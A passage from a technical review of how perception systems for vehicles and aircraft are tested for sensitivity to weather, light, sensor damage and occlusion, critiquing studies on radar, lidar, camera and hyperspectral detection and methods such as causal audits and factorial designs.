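The ranking applies to a single photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether it holds for others. It also depends on the output measure. They used the log-odds of the predicted probability, log[p/(1 − p)], because a polynomial can take values outside the range of 0 to 1. On this scale, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.91, though only the second could affect whether a factory rejects a part. A factor could therefore rank high just by making a confident classifier slightly more or less confident. A target sensitivity analysis of wrong answers would avoid this problem.

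In a second experiment, Bahr and colleagues changed the real conditions instead of the image. They tested a classifier that BMW uses to check emblems on cars, using 100 photographs of an emblem taken at different angles and light levels up to 7,000 lux. Rotation alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness alone for 23% and their interaction for 40%. The surrogate's relative error was 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld, so the small difference between the interaction and rotation is not reliable. The strong interaction itself is more believable, and it means that testing the angles at only one light level would not be enough.

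### Causes and their effects

The emblem experiment varied a cause (the light in the room), while the weld experiment varied an effect (the brightness of the image). More light in a room also changes reflections, shadows and often the camera's settings, but multiplying every pixel by 1.5 changes none of these. Altered photographs keep the detail of real scenes, which simulators struggle to match, but their main weakness is that they include only the effects the tester thought to add.

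A ranking of effects is also harder to turn into a test plan. If motion blur ranks first, a tester has to work out whether to vary the light, the exposure time or the speed of the car. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues varied fog density and sun height in a simulator, so they could use the results directly to choose conditions for a second set of experiments.

But a simulator reproduces only the effects that someone has programmed into it. The flight simulator drew shadows but apparently no light rain, and Ngo and colleagues found that their radar model deviated most from reality when the car turned. They attributed this to simplified models of the antenna and of the car's reflections. A factor can therefore look harmless in simulation either because the network is robust to it or because the simulator omits the effect that causes failures. A tester can distinguish the two by checking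 whether the raw images or radar signals change as they should when the factor changes.

Drenkow and colleagues partly combined the two approaches. They altered photographs and also rendered scenes with software that simulates the physics of light, which let them set exposure, ISO and focal length directly. These settings produce blur and noise in the right order and in realistic combinations, but the scene itself is still artificial. The researchers also estimated the effects of such settings from images in which nobody had controlled them, which requires assumptions about how the settings influence one another.

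Altered photographs would probably have led to the wrong conclusion about TaxiNet. Darkening or brightening a picture taken at noon would have shown how the network responds to the light level, but it would not have moved the shadow.

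## Physical tests and data collected without control

Real sensors respond to effects that nobody thought to simulate. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025), Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested radars behind pieces of car bumper, where many cars mount them. An aftermarket bumper lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 decibel compared with the manufacturer's own, although both were marked as the same plastic. The aftermarket part was 0.1 to 0.2 mm thicker, and the researchers think it may also have absorbed more water from the air.

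Each condition in a physical test requires a crew, a vehicle and time, so physical tests cover few combinations of conditions. Recordings from ordinary roads are plentiful, but the tester has no control over which combinations they contain.

### Radar, lidar and cameras on a test track

The same institute published a general method for such tests in 2023. Stowe, Beale and colleagues, in *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors*, mounted radars, lidars and cameras on one car and recorded them all at once, while satellite receivers located the vehicles to within 10 cm. They used three manoeuvres:

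- In the range sweep, the car drops back from a second car and then catches up, which varies the distance.
- In the lane slalom, the car weaves towards a parked car, which moves the target sideways across the sensors' view.
- In the turning circle, the car stands still while the second car drives in circles in front of it and shows its different sides.

The crew could vary the speed, the lane offset, the width and frequency of the weaving, and the viewing angle. They also added rain from towers beside the road, oncoming headlights at dusk, and sandblasted covers that imitate a worn sensor surface. The main outputs were distance error and maximum detection range.

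The example values in the paper allow 324 manoeuvres, not counting the type of lane marking. With rain on or off, two light levels and three states of the sensor surface, a full factorial design would take 3,888 runs. The team therefore began by judging which combinations mattered for each sensor. They then ran a screening design with two to four levels per factor, and planned to add levels wherever the response looked curved or two factors interacted. The main risk is in the first step, which can exclude an unexpected interaction before anyone has measured it.

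Stowe and colleagues say that they calculated sensitivities to the test factors, but they published plots and detection ranges instead of indices. The last column below, worked out from their ranges, gives the one-factor-at-a-time effect of rain:

| Sensor | Data sheet (m) | Dry (m) | Rain (m) | Change from dry to rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with object detection | 250 | 133.3 | 116.3 | −13% |
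| Lidar, 32 beams | 100 | 37.5 | 29.2 | −22% |
| Lidar, solid state | 600 | 145.0 | 113.7 | −22% |
| Short-range radar, 24 GHz | 95 | 98.0 | 24.8 | −75% |
| Short-range radar, 77 GHz | 64 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 0% |
| Long-range radar, 77 GHz, wide scan | 100 | 102.2 | 100.5 | −2% |
| Long-range radar, 77 GHz, far scan | 250 | 203.2 | 203.2 | 0% |

The paper's text reports a loss of 10% or more in rain for all nine sensors tested, but the figures for the 77 GHz radars in its table don't match this.

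Rain affected the 24 GHz radar most. This radar reports finished objects, while the other radars report raw points, and Stowe and colleagues suspect that its tracking software works poorly in rain. For the sensors that report raw data, the analysts used the satellite positions to pick out the points that belonged to the target car. A perception system would have to find these points without that help, and would probably need more of them before it recognised a car. So the table mostly ranks the effect of rain on sensors, and the effect on a complete perception system could be larger.

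The tests also showed an interaction between the target's lane offset and the weather. The offset hardly affected the camera's distance error in dry weather, but it did in rain. The 32-beam lidar showed no such pattern. A tester who varied the offset only on a dry track would have wrongly concluded that it could be held constant when testing the camera.

### When the worst conditions leave no data

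The 2025 study looked at lasting damage, such as scratches, tree sap and poor repairs. The team began with extreme samples, including sandblasted laminated glass, clear silicone sealant in place of tree sap, and a bumper repair made of body filler and metal mesh. They held each sample in front of stationary sensors that faced a cone, a car, a speed sign and a pedestrian.

They ranked the samples by taking the absolute change in several measures from the undamaged baseline, scaling each change to run from 0 to 1, and averaging the results. Like μ* in the Morris method, this score gives improvements and losses equal weight. They kept five kinds of damage for cameras and lidars and five for radars. Plain body filler ranked fourth for radars, but they left it out because it behaved much like filler with mesh, which ranked second. They then made samples of each chosen kind at three severities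 and drove them round the test track.

In nine track trials with shellac over the lens, the camera never identified the target car. Those trials have no position error, so a ranking by mean error would leave out the worst results. Similarly, some damage appeared to strengthen the average radar echo, probably because the weak echoes had vanished and only the strong ones were averaged. A tester can avoid this problem by first counting every missing detection as a failure and then analysing the errors separately, much as target and conditional sensitivity analysis do.

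Stowe and colleagues also dropped the pedestrian after the screening stage, because the pedestrian's clothes returned such weak lidar signals. That made the materials easier to compare. In a study of failures, however, the same choice would remove the target the system is most likely to miss.

More damage did not always reduce the number of points the lidar received. With the target car 13 m away, a solid-state lidar received 495 points without damage, 428 through the thinnest sealant, 454 through the medium grade and 303 through the thickest. A single snapshot is weak evidence, but it shows why testing a factor at only two levels can mislead.

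The effect on complete vehicles was harder to predict. A car's driver-assistance features shut down, worked less well or were unaffected, depending on how the car processed the degraded signals and whether other sensors could compensate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) covered five vehicles on a closed track. Rain and ice affected systems with both radar and cameras, but less consistently than a system with cameras alone. A factor that ranks first for one sensor may therefore have little effect on a car with several sensors.

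### Fog and rain in a hall

*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with its own rain and fog system. A white Audi drove towards fixed sensors from 20 m away in dry air, light rain (16 mm an hour), heavy rain (98 mm an hour) and fog with a visibility of about 8 m. The team tested each weather condition in both daylight and darkness, giving a full factorial design with eight conditions.

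Camera performance was measured by the confidence scores of YOLOv5, an object detector that newer versions have since replaced. By day, fog lowered the scores most, and they recovered only when the car was close. At night, the only light came from the car's own lamps. The scores were then far lower in all weathers and the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The radar kept detecting the car in every condition. The lidar did worst in fog, where the number of points it received from the ground fell from about 14,000 to 2,000, compared with 8,000 in rain.

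Darkness and fog thus did more harm to the camera than rain did, but this fog was extreme. By the usual definition, visibility is the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. The share that survives a distance d in fog with visibility V is therefore

share = 0.05^(d/V)

At 20 m, only 0.06% of the light gets through fog with a visibility of 8 m, while 47% gets through if the visibility is 80 m. In the formula, the loss depends on the ratio of distance to visibility, so fog and distance interact.

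The distances were also short. At 30 miles per hour, a car that first recognises a stop sign at 20 m is too close to stop, even on a dry road. Some facilities allow wider ranges. A chamber in RISE's *Test Sites* can produce fog with visibility from 10 to 1,000 m, and the track in *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* has artificial rain along 200 m of road.

Sezgin and colleagues found that the camera's foggy daylight images had the highest contrast, because the fog in this hall spread the brightness values over a wider range. Imitating this fog by lowering the contrast of a clear photograph would have changed the measured contrast in the wrong direction.

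*Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) used the same hall to test two newer detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, on a pedestrian dummy up to 50 m away. In dry air, YOLO11x detected the dummy at every distance, with a confidence of 0.72 at 50 m. At 40 m, its confidence was 0.51 in rain of 80 mm an hour, and it missed the dummy at 100 mm an hour. DETR's confidence was 0.87 at both rain rates. DETR handled the rain better, but the two detectors' confidence scores may not be comparable, so they don't show how much more often DETR is right.

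Fog affected YOLO11x abruptly. With the dummy 10 m away, reducing visibility from 30 to 10 m cuts the light that gets through the fog from 37% to 5%, yet YOLO11x's confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. At longer distances in thick fog, it failed to detect the dummy. Testing only at 10 m would have made fog seem nearly harmless.

The dataset consists of 90 recorded sequences:

| Weather | Light | Distances | Sequences |
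|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Normal, dim, dark | 10 | 30 |
| Rain, five intensities | One setting | 10 | 50 |
| Fog, clearing gradually | One setting | 10 | 10 |

No sequence combines rain or fog with darkness, so the data can't show the interaction between weather and darkness that caused the invented detector's failures. Recording every kind of weather in all three lighting conditions would have taken 210 sequences.

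Fog is also hard to hold steady. Fadl and colleagues filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 m, then recorded for around ten minutes while it cleared. Drifting layers of fog made the readings fluctuate, so the researchers advise using images from at least 30 consecutive seconds. Because the fog always went from thick to thin, the effect of anything else that changed over those ten minutes, such as moisture on a lens, would be hard to separate from the effect of visibility. Running the conditions in random order would normally prevent this.

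Testers can collect more data from each filling of fog by placing many objects in it. Ritter (2025) describes a December 2024 test in a 200 m weather chamber, with 16 objects placed from 49 m (a pallet) to 190 m (a car). Part of the test took place in fog with a visibility of 80 m. Testing many objects at once saves a lot of time, but nearly every object stood at only one distance. If a sensor detects the bricks at 60 m and misses the motorcyclist at 160 m, the tester can't tell whether the object or the distance was the cause. Repeating the test with the objects at different distances would separate the two effects.

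### Why recordings from the road can mislead

Ordinary driving provides every combination of conditions that occurs on the road, at low cost, but the conditions change together. At night, for example, a camera usually lengthens its exposure and raises its gain, which adds motion blur and noise. This can happen even in a controlled test, as when Sezgin and colleagues controlled the light in the hall but apparently not the camera's exposure. Their blurriest images were taken in the dark, and they suspect that the camera had automatically chosen a longer exposure.

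Suppose a tester wants to know how much harm a long exposure does and has 2,000 recorded images, with these miss rates:

| | Short exposure | Long exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.05 (900 images) | 0.10 (100 images) |
| Night | 0.25 (100 images) | 0.30 (900 images) |

Over all images, the miss rate is 0.07 for short exposures and 0.28 for long ones. This difference of 0.21 overstates the effect of exposure, because a long exposure adds only 0.05 to the miss rate, both by day and by night. The rest of the difference arises because most long exposures are night images, and darkness also causes misses in other ways. Darkness is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the factor under study and the output.

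The remedy is to compare long and short exposures within each light level and then average the results, weighted by how common each light level is:

½ × (0.10 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.05

Statisticians call this *adjusting* for darkness.

Adjusting for every recorded factor can give the wrong answer. Suppose the tester asks how much nightfall raises this camera's miss rate. The overall miss rate is 0.055 by day and 0.295 by night. The difference of 0.24 is the right answer, because the longer exposure at night is part of nightfall's effect. Adjusting for exposure would give 0.20, which is the effect of darkness on a camera with a fixed exposure.

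The tester also has to decide whether to adjust for noise, which depends on how the camera sets its gain. If the camera sets gain by the light level alone, adjusting for darkness also removes the influence of gain on the exposure result. If it raises gain whenever it shortens the exposure, the added noise is part of the effect of a short exposure, and adjusting for gain would hide it. The tester has to know how the camera works, because the numbers in the table aren't enough to tell which case applies.

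The comparison also needs some images of each kind. If the camera used long exposures every night, the tester would have no short night exposures for comparison and could only guess their miss rate.

### Audits based on a causal graph

Drenkow and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for testing neural networks, which they call a causality-driven robustness audit. The tester first draws a *causal graph*, in which each factor is a point. An arrow from one factor to another means the first directly influences the second. In the example above, arrows would run from darkness to exposure and from both to the image. The graph may not contain loops.

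The quantity to estimate is the *average causal effect* of changing a factor V from v to ṽ:

ACE = E[M | do(V = ṽ)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

M is the performance measure, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expression do(V = v) means setting V to v for every image, regardless of the value the other factors would have given it. This removes all arrows into V from the graph. Factors that V influences still change with it, so the effect of nightfall would include the effect of the longer exposure it causes.

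Nobody actually has to set the factor. Standard rules use the arrows to find the *adjustment variables* W, the factors whose influence the tester has to remove. An estimator μ̂ then learns to predict M from V and W. Drenkow and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The estimator makes two predictions for each image, one with V = ṽ and one with V = v, while W stays as recorded. The average difference is the estimated effect:

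ACE ≈ (1/n) Σ [μ̂(w, ṽ) − μ̂(w, v)]

To check the estimates against true effects, they generated ten artificial domains, each with five image corruptions and a random graph in which any two corruptions had a 50% chance of being linked. For each domain, they altered 50,000 photographs with corruption severities drawn according to the graph. They tested three image classifiers, ResNet50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. To find the true effects, they set one corruption at a time to severity 0 or 1 in new sets of images and measured the change in accuracy.

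The estimates were off by an average of 0.76 to 0.91 percentage points, depending on the classifier. That is accurate enough to separate large effects from small ones, but the average effect was only about 5 points, so factors with similar effects can be ranked in the wrong order. In one domain, Gaussian noise lowered ResNet50's performance by 11.2 points and a change in saturation lowered it by 10.5, but the estimated drops were 8.5 and 11.1, which reversed their order.

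The true effects also show how little a corruption's effect in isolation reveals about its effect among others. For ResNet50 in one of the domains, the losses in accuracy were:

| Corruption | Alone (points) | Among the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 29.1 | 7.0 |
| Shot noise | 19.0 | 3.6 |
| Pixelation | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Saturation | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | 7.0 |

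Shot noise drops from second to last, while saturation rises from fourth to first. A tester who relied on single corruptions, as in ImageNet-C, would have studied the wrong ones for this domain. One likely reason for the smaller effects is that the other corruptions had already lowered accuracy so much that there was less left to lose. ResNet50 classified 76% of clean images correctly but only 40% of the images in this domain. A corruption can also have a larger effect when combined with others. Reduced contrast lowered the same classifier's accuracy by 14.1 points alone and by 27.2 points in another domain.

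A factor can have little effect on a model that performs poorly. In a further test with rendered scenes, Drenkow and colleagues audited models that divide an image into its objects. One of them, GENESISv2, was hardly sensitive to any factor but performed poorly under all conditions.

Because a tester might draw the graph wrongly, the audit was repeated with faulty graphs. Adding up to four false arrows raised the average error by no more than 0.04 points, and removing up to four true ones raised it by about 0.4 points. These results may be less reassuring than they seem, because a random graph of this kind has only about five arrows. With most of them removed, the audit adjusts for very little and comes close to a raw comparison. If the estimates were still nearly right, confounding may have been mild in these domains.

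Leaving a factor out of the graph could do more harm than leaving out an arrow. These tests did not cover that case, because the graph always included all five corruptions and their severities were recorded. On the road, few people record how dirty a lens is. If lenses are dirtier in winter, when people drive more in the dark, an audit without dirt in its graph would attribute some of the dirt's effect to darkness.

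All of these results come from simulated data. Drenkow and colleagues wanted to use real photographs, but public image sets rarely include each picture's exposure time, aperture and gain, often because somebody removed them for privacy or to save space. They also did not address how to verify the graph for a particular real domain. The method can run on field data without changes, but they did not test its accuracy there. A fleet operator that records its camera settings could try it and check a few of the estimates on a test track.

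### Do physical and simulated rankings agree?

No published study seems to rank the same factors for the same perception system in both simulation and physical tests and compare the two orders. The closest evidence concerns individual results. Leclerc and colleagues found that a classifier's answers on rendered and real objects agreed in 85% of cases, but did not check whether the factors came out in the same order.

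There are reasons to expect differences for weather. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) points out that current radar and lidar models represent only the primary effects of rain and fog, and tries to correct one such model with measurements. A secondary effect might be the film of water on a radar's cover, which Sezgin and colleagues suggest as a reason their radar received fewer points from the car in rain. Correcting a model with measurements should make it more realistic, but its agreement with those measurements is then no longer independent evidence for its ranking.

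Even two kinds of physical test can give different results. Manufacturers base their data sheets on tightly controlled tests, and according to those sheets, the solid-state lidar had by far the longest range of the sensors in the 2023 study. On the dry track, its range was second to that of the long-range radar, and in rain it was also shorter than the camera's.

The results for bumper repairs are more encouraging. Filler with mesh ranked second among the radar samples in the stationary tests. On the track, it significantly reduced the number of points from a car within 45 m in four of the five sets of radar data, more than any other kind of damage. But Stowe and colleagues tested only the chosen kinds of damage on the track, so those tests could not have revealed whether the stationary tests had wrongly ranked some other kind near the bottom.

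## Two studies that screened first and then tested the leading factors more closely

Stowe and colleagues took only the kinds of damage that had scored worst in stationary tests to the track. In two studies from 2026, researchers used a similar two-stage plan in simulation, where it is practical to run a complete grid of conditions. They first varied many factors coarsely, then examined the most influential ones in more detail. Vassilev and colleagues, who set the stop-sign limit of 25.55 m, widened the ranges of these factors in the second stage to see how badly perception could fail. Cañas and Kerekes (2026), in *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*, sampled their leading factors more finely to find the values at which detection starts to collapse.

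### Stop signs in simulated weather

Vassilev and colleagues used CARLA, the simulator in which Ngo and colleagues recreated their radar drive. A car approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour, and five object detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR) look for the sign in the camera's images. At each distance, the detectors' confidences p give a mean and a standard deviation:

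μ = (1/5) · Σ p_m

σ = √[ (1/5) · Σ (p_m − μ)² ]

A run passes if μ reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign and stays at or above 0.75 from then on. If one network misses the sign completely, the other four have to average 0.94, and if two miss it, the run fails regardless of the other three. Vassilev and colleagues wanted strong agreement among the networks because false alarms can make a car behave erratically.

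Their screening set had six factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Cloud | 0, 33, 67% |
| Rain | 0, 33, 67% |
| Fog density | 0, 33, 67% |
| Sun's compass direction (azimuth) | 0, 120, 240° |
| Sun's height (altitude) | −10, 23, 57° |
| Occlusion | None, low, moderate, high |

They ran all 3⁵ × 4 = 972 combinations. At the low occlusion level, a parked ambulance hides a little of the sign, and at the moderate level it hides more. At the high level, a fire truck is apparently parked behind the sign, where it hides none of the sign but makes it harder to pick out from the background. The four occlusion conditions therefore differ in more than how much of the sign is hidden.

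To find the leading weather factors, Vassilev and colleagues plotted YOLOv8's mean confidence against distance for each combination of fog density and occlusion, with each curve averaging 81 runs. Confidence fell as the fog thickened in all four occlusion conditions. They also drew a heat map of the standard deviation for each of the ten pairs of weather factors. In the map for fog and sun height, the standard deviation rose towards the thickest fog and the lowest sun. They concluded that fog and sun height had the most impact of the five weather factors, and reported similar trends for the other networks.

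They did not calculate any sensitivity indices, although their grid was ideal for it. If the output is the distance at which mean confidence reaches 0.75, and all values in the table are equally likely, fog's first-order index is the variance of the average outputs at the three fog levels, divided by the variance of the output over all 972 runs. The same runs give the indices of the other five factors and of every interaction, without a surrogate or further simulation. The charts suggest that fog matters more than cloud, but they don't show by how much, or whether occlusion matters more than either.

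The choice of levels probably also reduced the measured effect of the sun's azimuth. In a later run, Vassilev and colleagues put the sun directly ahead of the car by setting its azimuth to 180 degrees. In the screening set, the sun was never within 60 degrees of that direction, and its lowest position above the horizon was 23 degrees. The main reason to expect azimuth to matter is that a low sun can shine straight into the camera. No screening run included that condition, so azimuth's absence from the leading factors doesn't show that glare is harmless.

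### When all the networks agree

The standard deviation σ measures how much the networks disagree. Vassilev and colleagues treat a high σ as a sign of degraded performance, and they chose which weather factors to refine in their second set by how much each one affected σ. This measure is useful on the road because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. If three networks report a stop sign and two don't, some of them are wrong.

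But networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose fog affects the five detectors as follows:

| | Confidences | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Moderate fog | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Thick fog | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who compared only clear air with thick fog would find that fog has no effect on σ, although thick fog makes every network miss the sign. The networks disagree most when they are starting to fail, and they stop disagreeing once they all fail. A factor that causes partial failures can therefore rank above one that causes total failures, and extending a factor's range into worse conditions can lower its score.

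Vassilev and colleagues noticed this themselves and call a low σ together with a low μ a critical sign of systemic failure, because all the models then agree on the wrong answer. Ranking the factors by μ, or by whether the run failed, would avoid the problem. σ could still be used alongside them to distinguish runs where all the models are wrong from runs where they disagree.

The published heat maps are also hard to interpret because they show results for YOLOv8 alone. The spread in these maps must therefore come from differences among that one network's outputs, presumably between the runs that share a cell. Each cell pools up to 108 runs with different occlusion, rain and other conditions. A high value might mean that the network performs well in some of those runs and badly in others, which is closer to an interaction between factors than to poor performance.

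### An ambulance in good weather

In one run from the screening set, there was no cloud, rain or fog, the sun was 23 degrees above the horizon, and the only obstacle was the ambulance at the moderate level. The mean confidence was effectively zero at 25.55 m and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 m from the sign, much too late to stop. In the baseline run, with a higher sun and no ambulance, the mean confidence passed 0.75 well before the limit.

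Vassilev and colleagues describe three more runs with the same ambulance in worse weather:

| Weather, with the ambulance | μ at 25.55 m | μ reaches 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| 67% rain at night | Near 0 | 12.55 m |
| 67% rain and 33% cloud by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 67% cloud, 33% rain and 33% fog at night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |

They attribute the third failure to the combined effect of rain and the ambulance, and say that the combination in the last run made matters worse. But the ambulance alone had delayed recognition to about 13 m, so all four runs would have failed even in perfect weather. The worst weather in the table delayed it by only another metre or two. The weather did make confidence less steady. In the rain at night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, then fell to 0.55 before recovering.

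A likely reason is that the ambulance blocks so much of the sign that the networks can't recognise it from further away, whatever the weather. If so, fog and occlusion interact, because fog matters a great deal when the sign is in full view and much less when something covers it. Averaging fog's effect over all four occlusion conditions would then understate its effect on an unobstructed sign. It would be more informative to report fog's effect separately for each occlusion condition, as in the YOLOv8 curves, and to rank occlusion alongside the weather.

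The limit is too short for wet roads. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for every run to have one standard version of the experiment, but two-thirds of the screening set, or 648 runs, included rain. By their own formula, a car at this speed needs 50.72 m to stop on wet asphalt. Using the dry-road limit doesn't affect rankings based on σ or on the confidence curves, but it would affect any count of failures. If the networks could recognise even a clean sign only from 45 m, every run on a wet road would fail under the correct limit, and rain would become a leading cause of failure. Correcting the limit might require new simulations, since the published examples give no confidence values beyond 43.55 m.

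### Harder conditions and a real car

Vassilev and colleagues' second set had 1,056 runs. They extended cloud, rain and fog to the full range of 0 to 100%. The sun could now be anywhere from 90 degrees below the horizon to directly overhead, in any direction. They also added trees, bushes, poles, a pedestrian, graffiti and altered signs, for a total of twelve objects and sign changes.

On a clear day with the sun at 75 degrees, they changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. Mean confidence stayed around 0.65 from 43.55 to 34.55 m, then fell to 0.15 at 31.55 m. The standard deviation narrowed as confidence fell, because the networks were now consistently failing to detect the sign. At the limit, mean confidence was 0.40. It then rose to 0.70, fell to 0.42 at 16.55 m and stayed high only from about 8 m. Altering the sign was thus enough to cause a failure in ideal weather, and the screening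 set had contained no altered signs.

Other published runs from this set allow a rough comparison:

| Obstacle | Fog | Sun height | μ at 25.55 m | Reliable recognition from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | 0% | 75° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign | 0% | −10° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign | 71% | 10° | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, with 100% cloud and rain | 57% | 10° | 0.70 | 8 m |

Vassilev and colleagues cite the run at −10 degrees as further evidence that sun height plays a significant role, and say that even small changes in it can have a profound effect. The table doesn't support this, because the mean confidence at the limit was the same as in the run at 75 degrees, when the sun was 85 degrees higher. They also attribute the failure to glare from a sun straight ahead, although they describe a height of −10 degrees as night in the screening set. A real sun ten degrees below the horizon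 can't shine into a lens, so any such glare in the simulation wouldn't occur on a real road.

Confidence at the limit fell from 0.40 to 0.02 in fog. However, the networks reached 0.75 at 11–12 m in fog but weren't reliably above it until about 8 m in clear air. Fog therefore looks harmful by one output measure and slightly helpful by another. These are single runs, and more than one factor changed between them, so they can't establish either effect. The tree run also shows how much the object matters. In full cloud, full rain and moderately thick fog, the networks did far better with a tree partly in front of the sign than with an ambulance on a clear day.

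Vassilev and colleagues then drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person, using only the images from the car's camera. The first drive was at a nominal 10 miles per hour, though the driver slowed to about 5. Mean confidence rose above 0.75 at 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it did not rise above 0.75 again until 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A planner that relied on these outputs might have begun to brake and then stopped braking.

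On the second drive, at 25 miles per hour, confidence stayed near zero from 39 m until the car reached its stopping distance of 19 m. The five networks agreed almost perfectly throughout this failure, so σ was very low. The mean confidence did not pass 0.75 until just before 13 m.

These drives show that sudden losses of confidence and unanimous misses also happen with a real camera. Vassilev and colleagues say the drives confirm that the simulations accurately reflect real perception, but they don't test the ranking of the weather factors, because fog and sun height were not varied. The main difference between the drives was speed, which the simulations held constant. CARLA's camera also shows none of the motion blur that real cameras have at higher speeds. Speed may explain why recognition came 15 m later on the faster drive, but so might a small change in where the person stood.

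Vassilev and colleagues call their decision to test every combination a more fundamental limitation than the others they list, because the number of runs grew so quickly with each added factor that they couldn't test more factors or finer steps. They suggest random sampling or a search guided by the scenarios with high sensitivity. By the count in the section on designs, 20 Morris trajectories for six factors would have taken 140 runs. However, the complete grid lets anyone with the outputs calculate the missing indices.

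### Targets smaller than a pixel

Cañas and Kerekes studied a very different task, in which an aircraft 10 km up searches for objects that may fill only part of one pixel. Because shape is no help at that size, a *hyperspectral* camera measures each pixel's light in many narrow wavelength bands, and a detector compares the resulting spectrum with the target's. The targets were seven pieces of felt and painted wood, such as grey felt and red wood, in forest, urban, rural and desert scenes.

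They simulated this with FASSP, a statistical model of the whole imaging chain. It starts with the average spectrum of each material and how it varies, then calculates how the atmosphere, the sensor and the processing change both, without rendering any images. The forest is modelled as 70% trees, 15% grass, 10% soil and 5% stone. The last step is a statistical detector such as a *matched filter*, which scores each pixel by its resemblance to the target and gives less weight to differences that are common in the background. The chain contains no neural network, and a run takes about 2.7 seconds.

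Kerekes's earlier paper, *Exploring Limits in Hyperspectral Unresolved Object Detection*, examined how the share of the pixel that the target fills, sensor noise and scene complexity limit detection. The new study covers seven factors, three of which need explanation.

*Contrast* is the Mahalanobis distance between the target's spectrum t and the average background spectrum m:

d = √[ (t − m)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (t − m) ]

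Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the background varies in each band and how the bands vary together. The formula measures the difference between target and background relative to the background's variation. In the forest, its value ranges from 24.9 for grey felt to 270.8 for red felt.

The *tail parameter* is the number of degrees of freedom of the Student's t-distribution that describes the detector's scores for background pixels. When it is low, more background pixels get extreme scores and can be mistaken for targets. With three degrees of freedom, about one score in 130 is above 5, compared with about one in 3,700 with ten degrees of freedom and about one in 3.5 million under a normal distribution.

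The *relative signal error* covers uncertainty in sensor calibration, atmospheric correction and spectral matching. It limits how high the signal-to-noise ratio can be.

These are the values for each stage:

| Factor | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility through haze | 2, 10, 50 km | 1, 2, 4, 6 … 18 km |
| Target's share of the pixel | 10, 20, 40, 80% | 5, 15, 25 … 95% |
| Contrast | Seven targets | Same seven targets |
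| Tail parameter | 2, 5, 10 | 2, 3, 4 … 11 |
| Relative signal error | 0, 3, 10% | 0% |
| Sun's angle from the vertical | 20, 40, 60° | 30° |
| Camera's angle from the vertical | 0, 20, 40° | 0° |

The coarse grid has 6,804 combinations for each type of scene, or 27,216 in all. The fine grid has 7,000 for each, or 28,000.

### An output measure for rare targets

A detector with a lower threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms. Testers usually plot the detection rate D against the false alarm rate F for every threshold and use the area under the curve as a score. This works poorly for rare targets. In an image with a million pixels, a false alarm rate of 0.001 means about a thousand false alarms, yet rates below 0.001 take up only a thousandth of the plot's width.

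Cañas and Kerekes therefore put the false alarm rate on a logarithmic scale:

wAUC = Σ D_i · log(F_(i+1) / F_i) / log(F_N / F_1)

Here D_i and F_i are the two rates at the i-th of N thresholds, in order of rising false alarm rate. Each tenfold step in the false alarm rate now counts equally. Suppose a detector finds 20% of targets at false alarm rates between one in a million and one in a thousand, and 90% at higher rates. The ordinary area is 0.90, but the weighted area is (3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9)/6 = 0.55. Starting the range at one in a billion would lower the weighted area to 0.43, so it can be compared between runs only if they use the same range.

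### Ranking by correlation

To rank the factors, Cañas and Kerekes calculated *Spearman's rank correlation* between each one and the wAUC. This method replaces the values of both with their ranks and measures how closely the ranks follow a straight line. A curved relationship scores as high as a straight one if it always rises or always falls. Visibility came first, followed by the target's share of the pixel, contrast and the tail parameter. The angles of the sun and camera came last, probably because the model corrects for the atmosphere. The results hardly differed between the four types of scene.

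A rank correlation can miss a factor, such as exposure time, that can harm detection at both ends of its range. It also misses effects that reverse when another factor changes. These problems probably did not affect the results for the leading factors here, because clearer air, larger targets and lighter tails all improved detection. They are more likely when the method is applied to exposure time or the direction of the sun.

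All the correlations were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.0004, but this means very little with 6,804 runs. A correlation of 0.043 would reach that level while explaining less than 0.2% of the variation in the ranks. The angles passed this test even though Cañas and Kerekes describe their influence as close to negligible. A p-value also measures how easily random sampling could have produced a result, but this grid is a fixed set of calculated values. The size of each correlation is more useful than its p-value. As with the stop signs, the complete grid could also have been used to calculate the exact share of variance due to each factor and interaction.

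### Finding the knee

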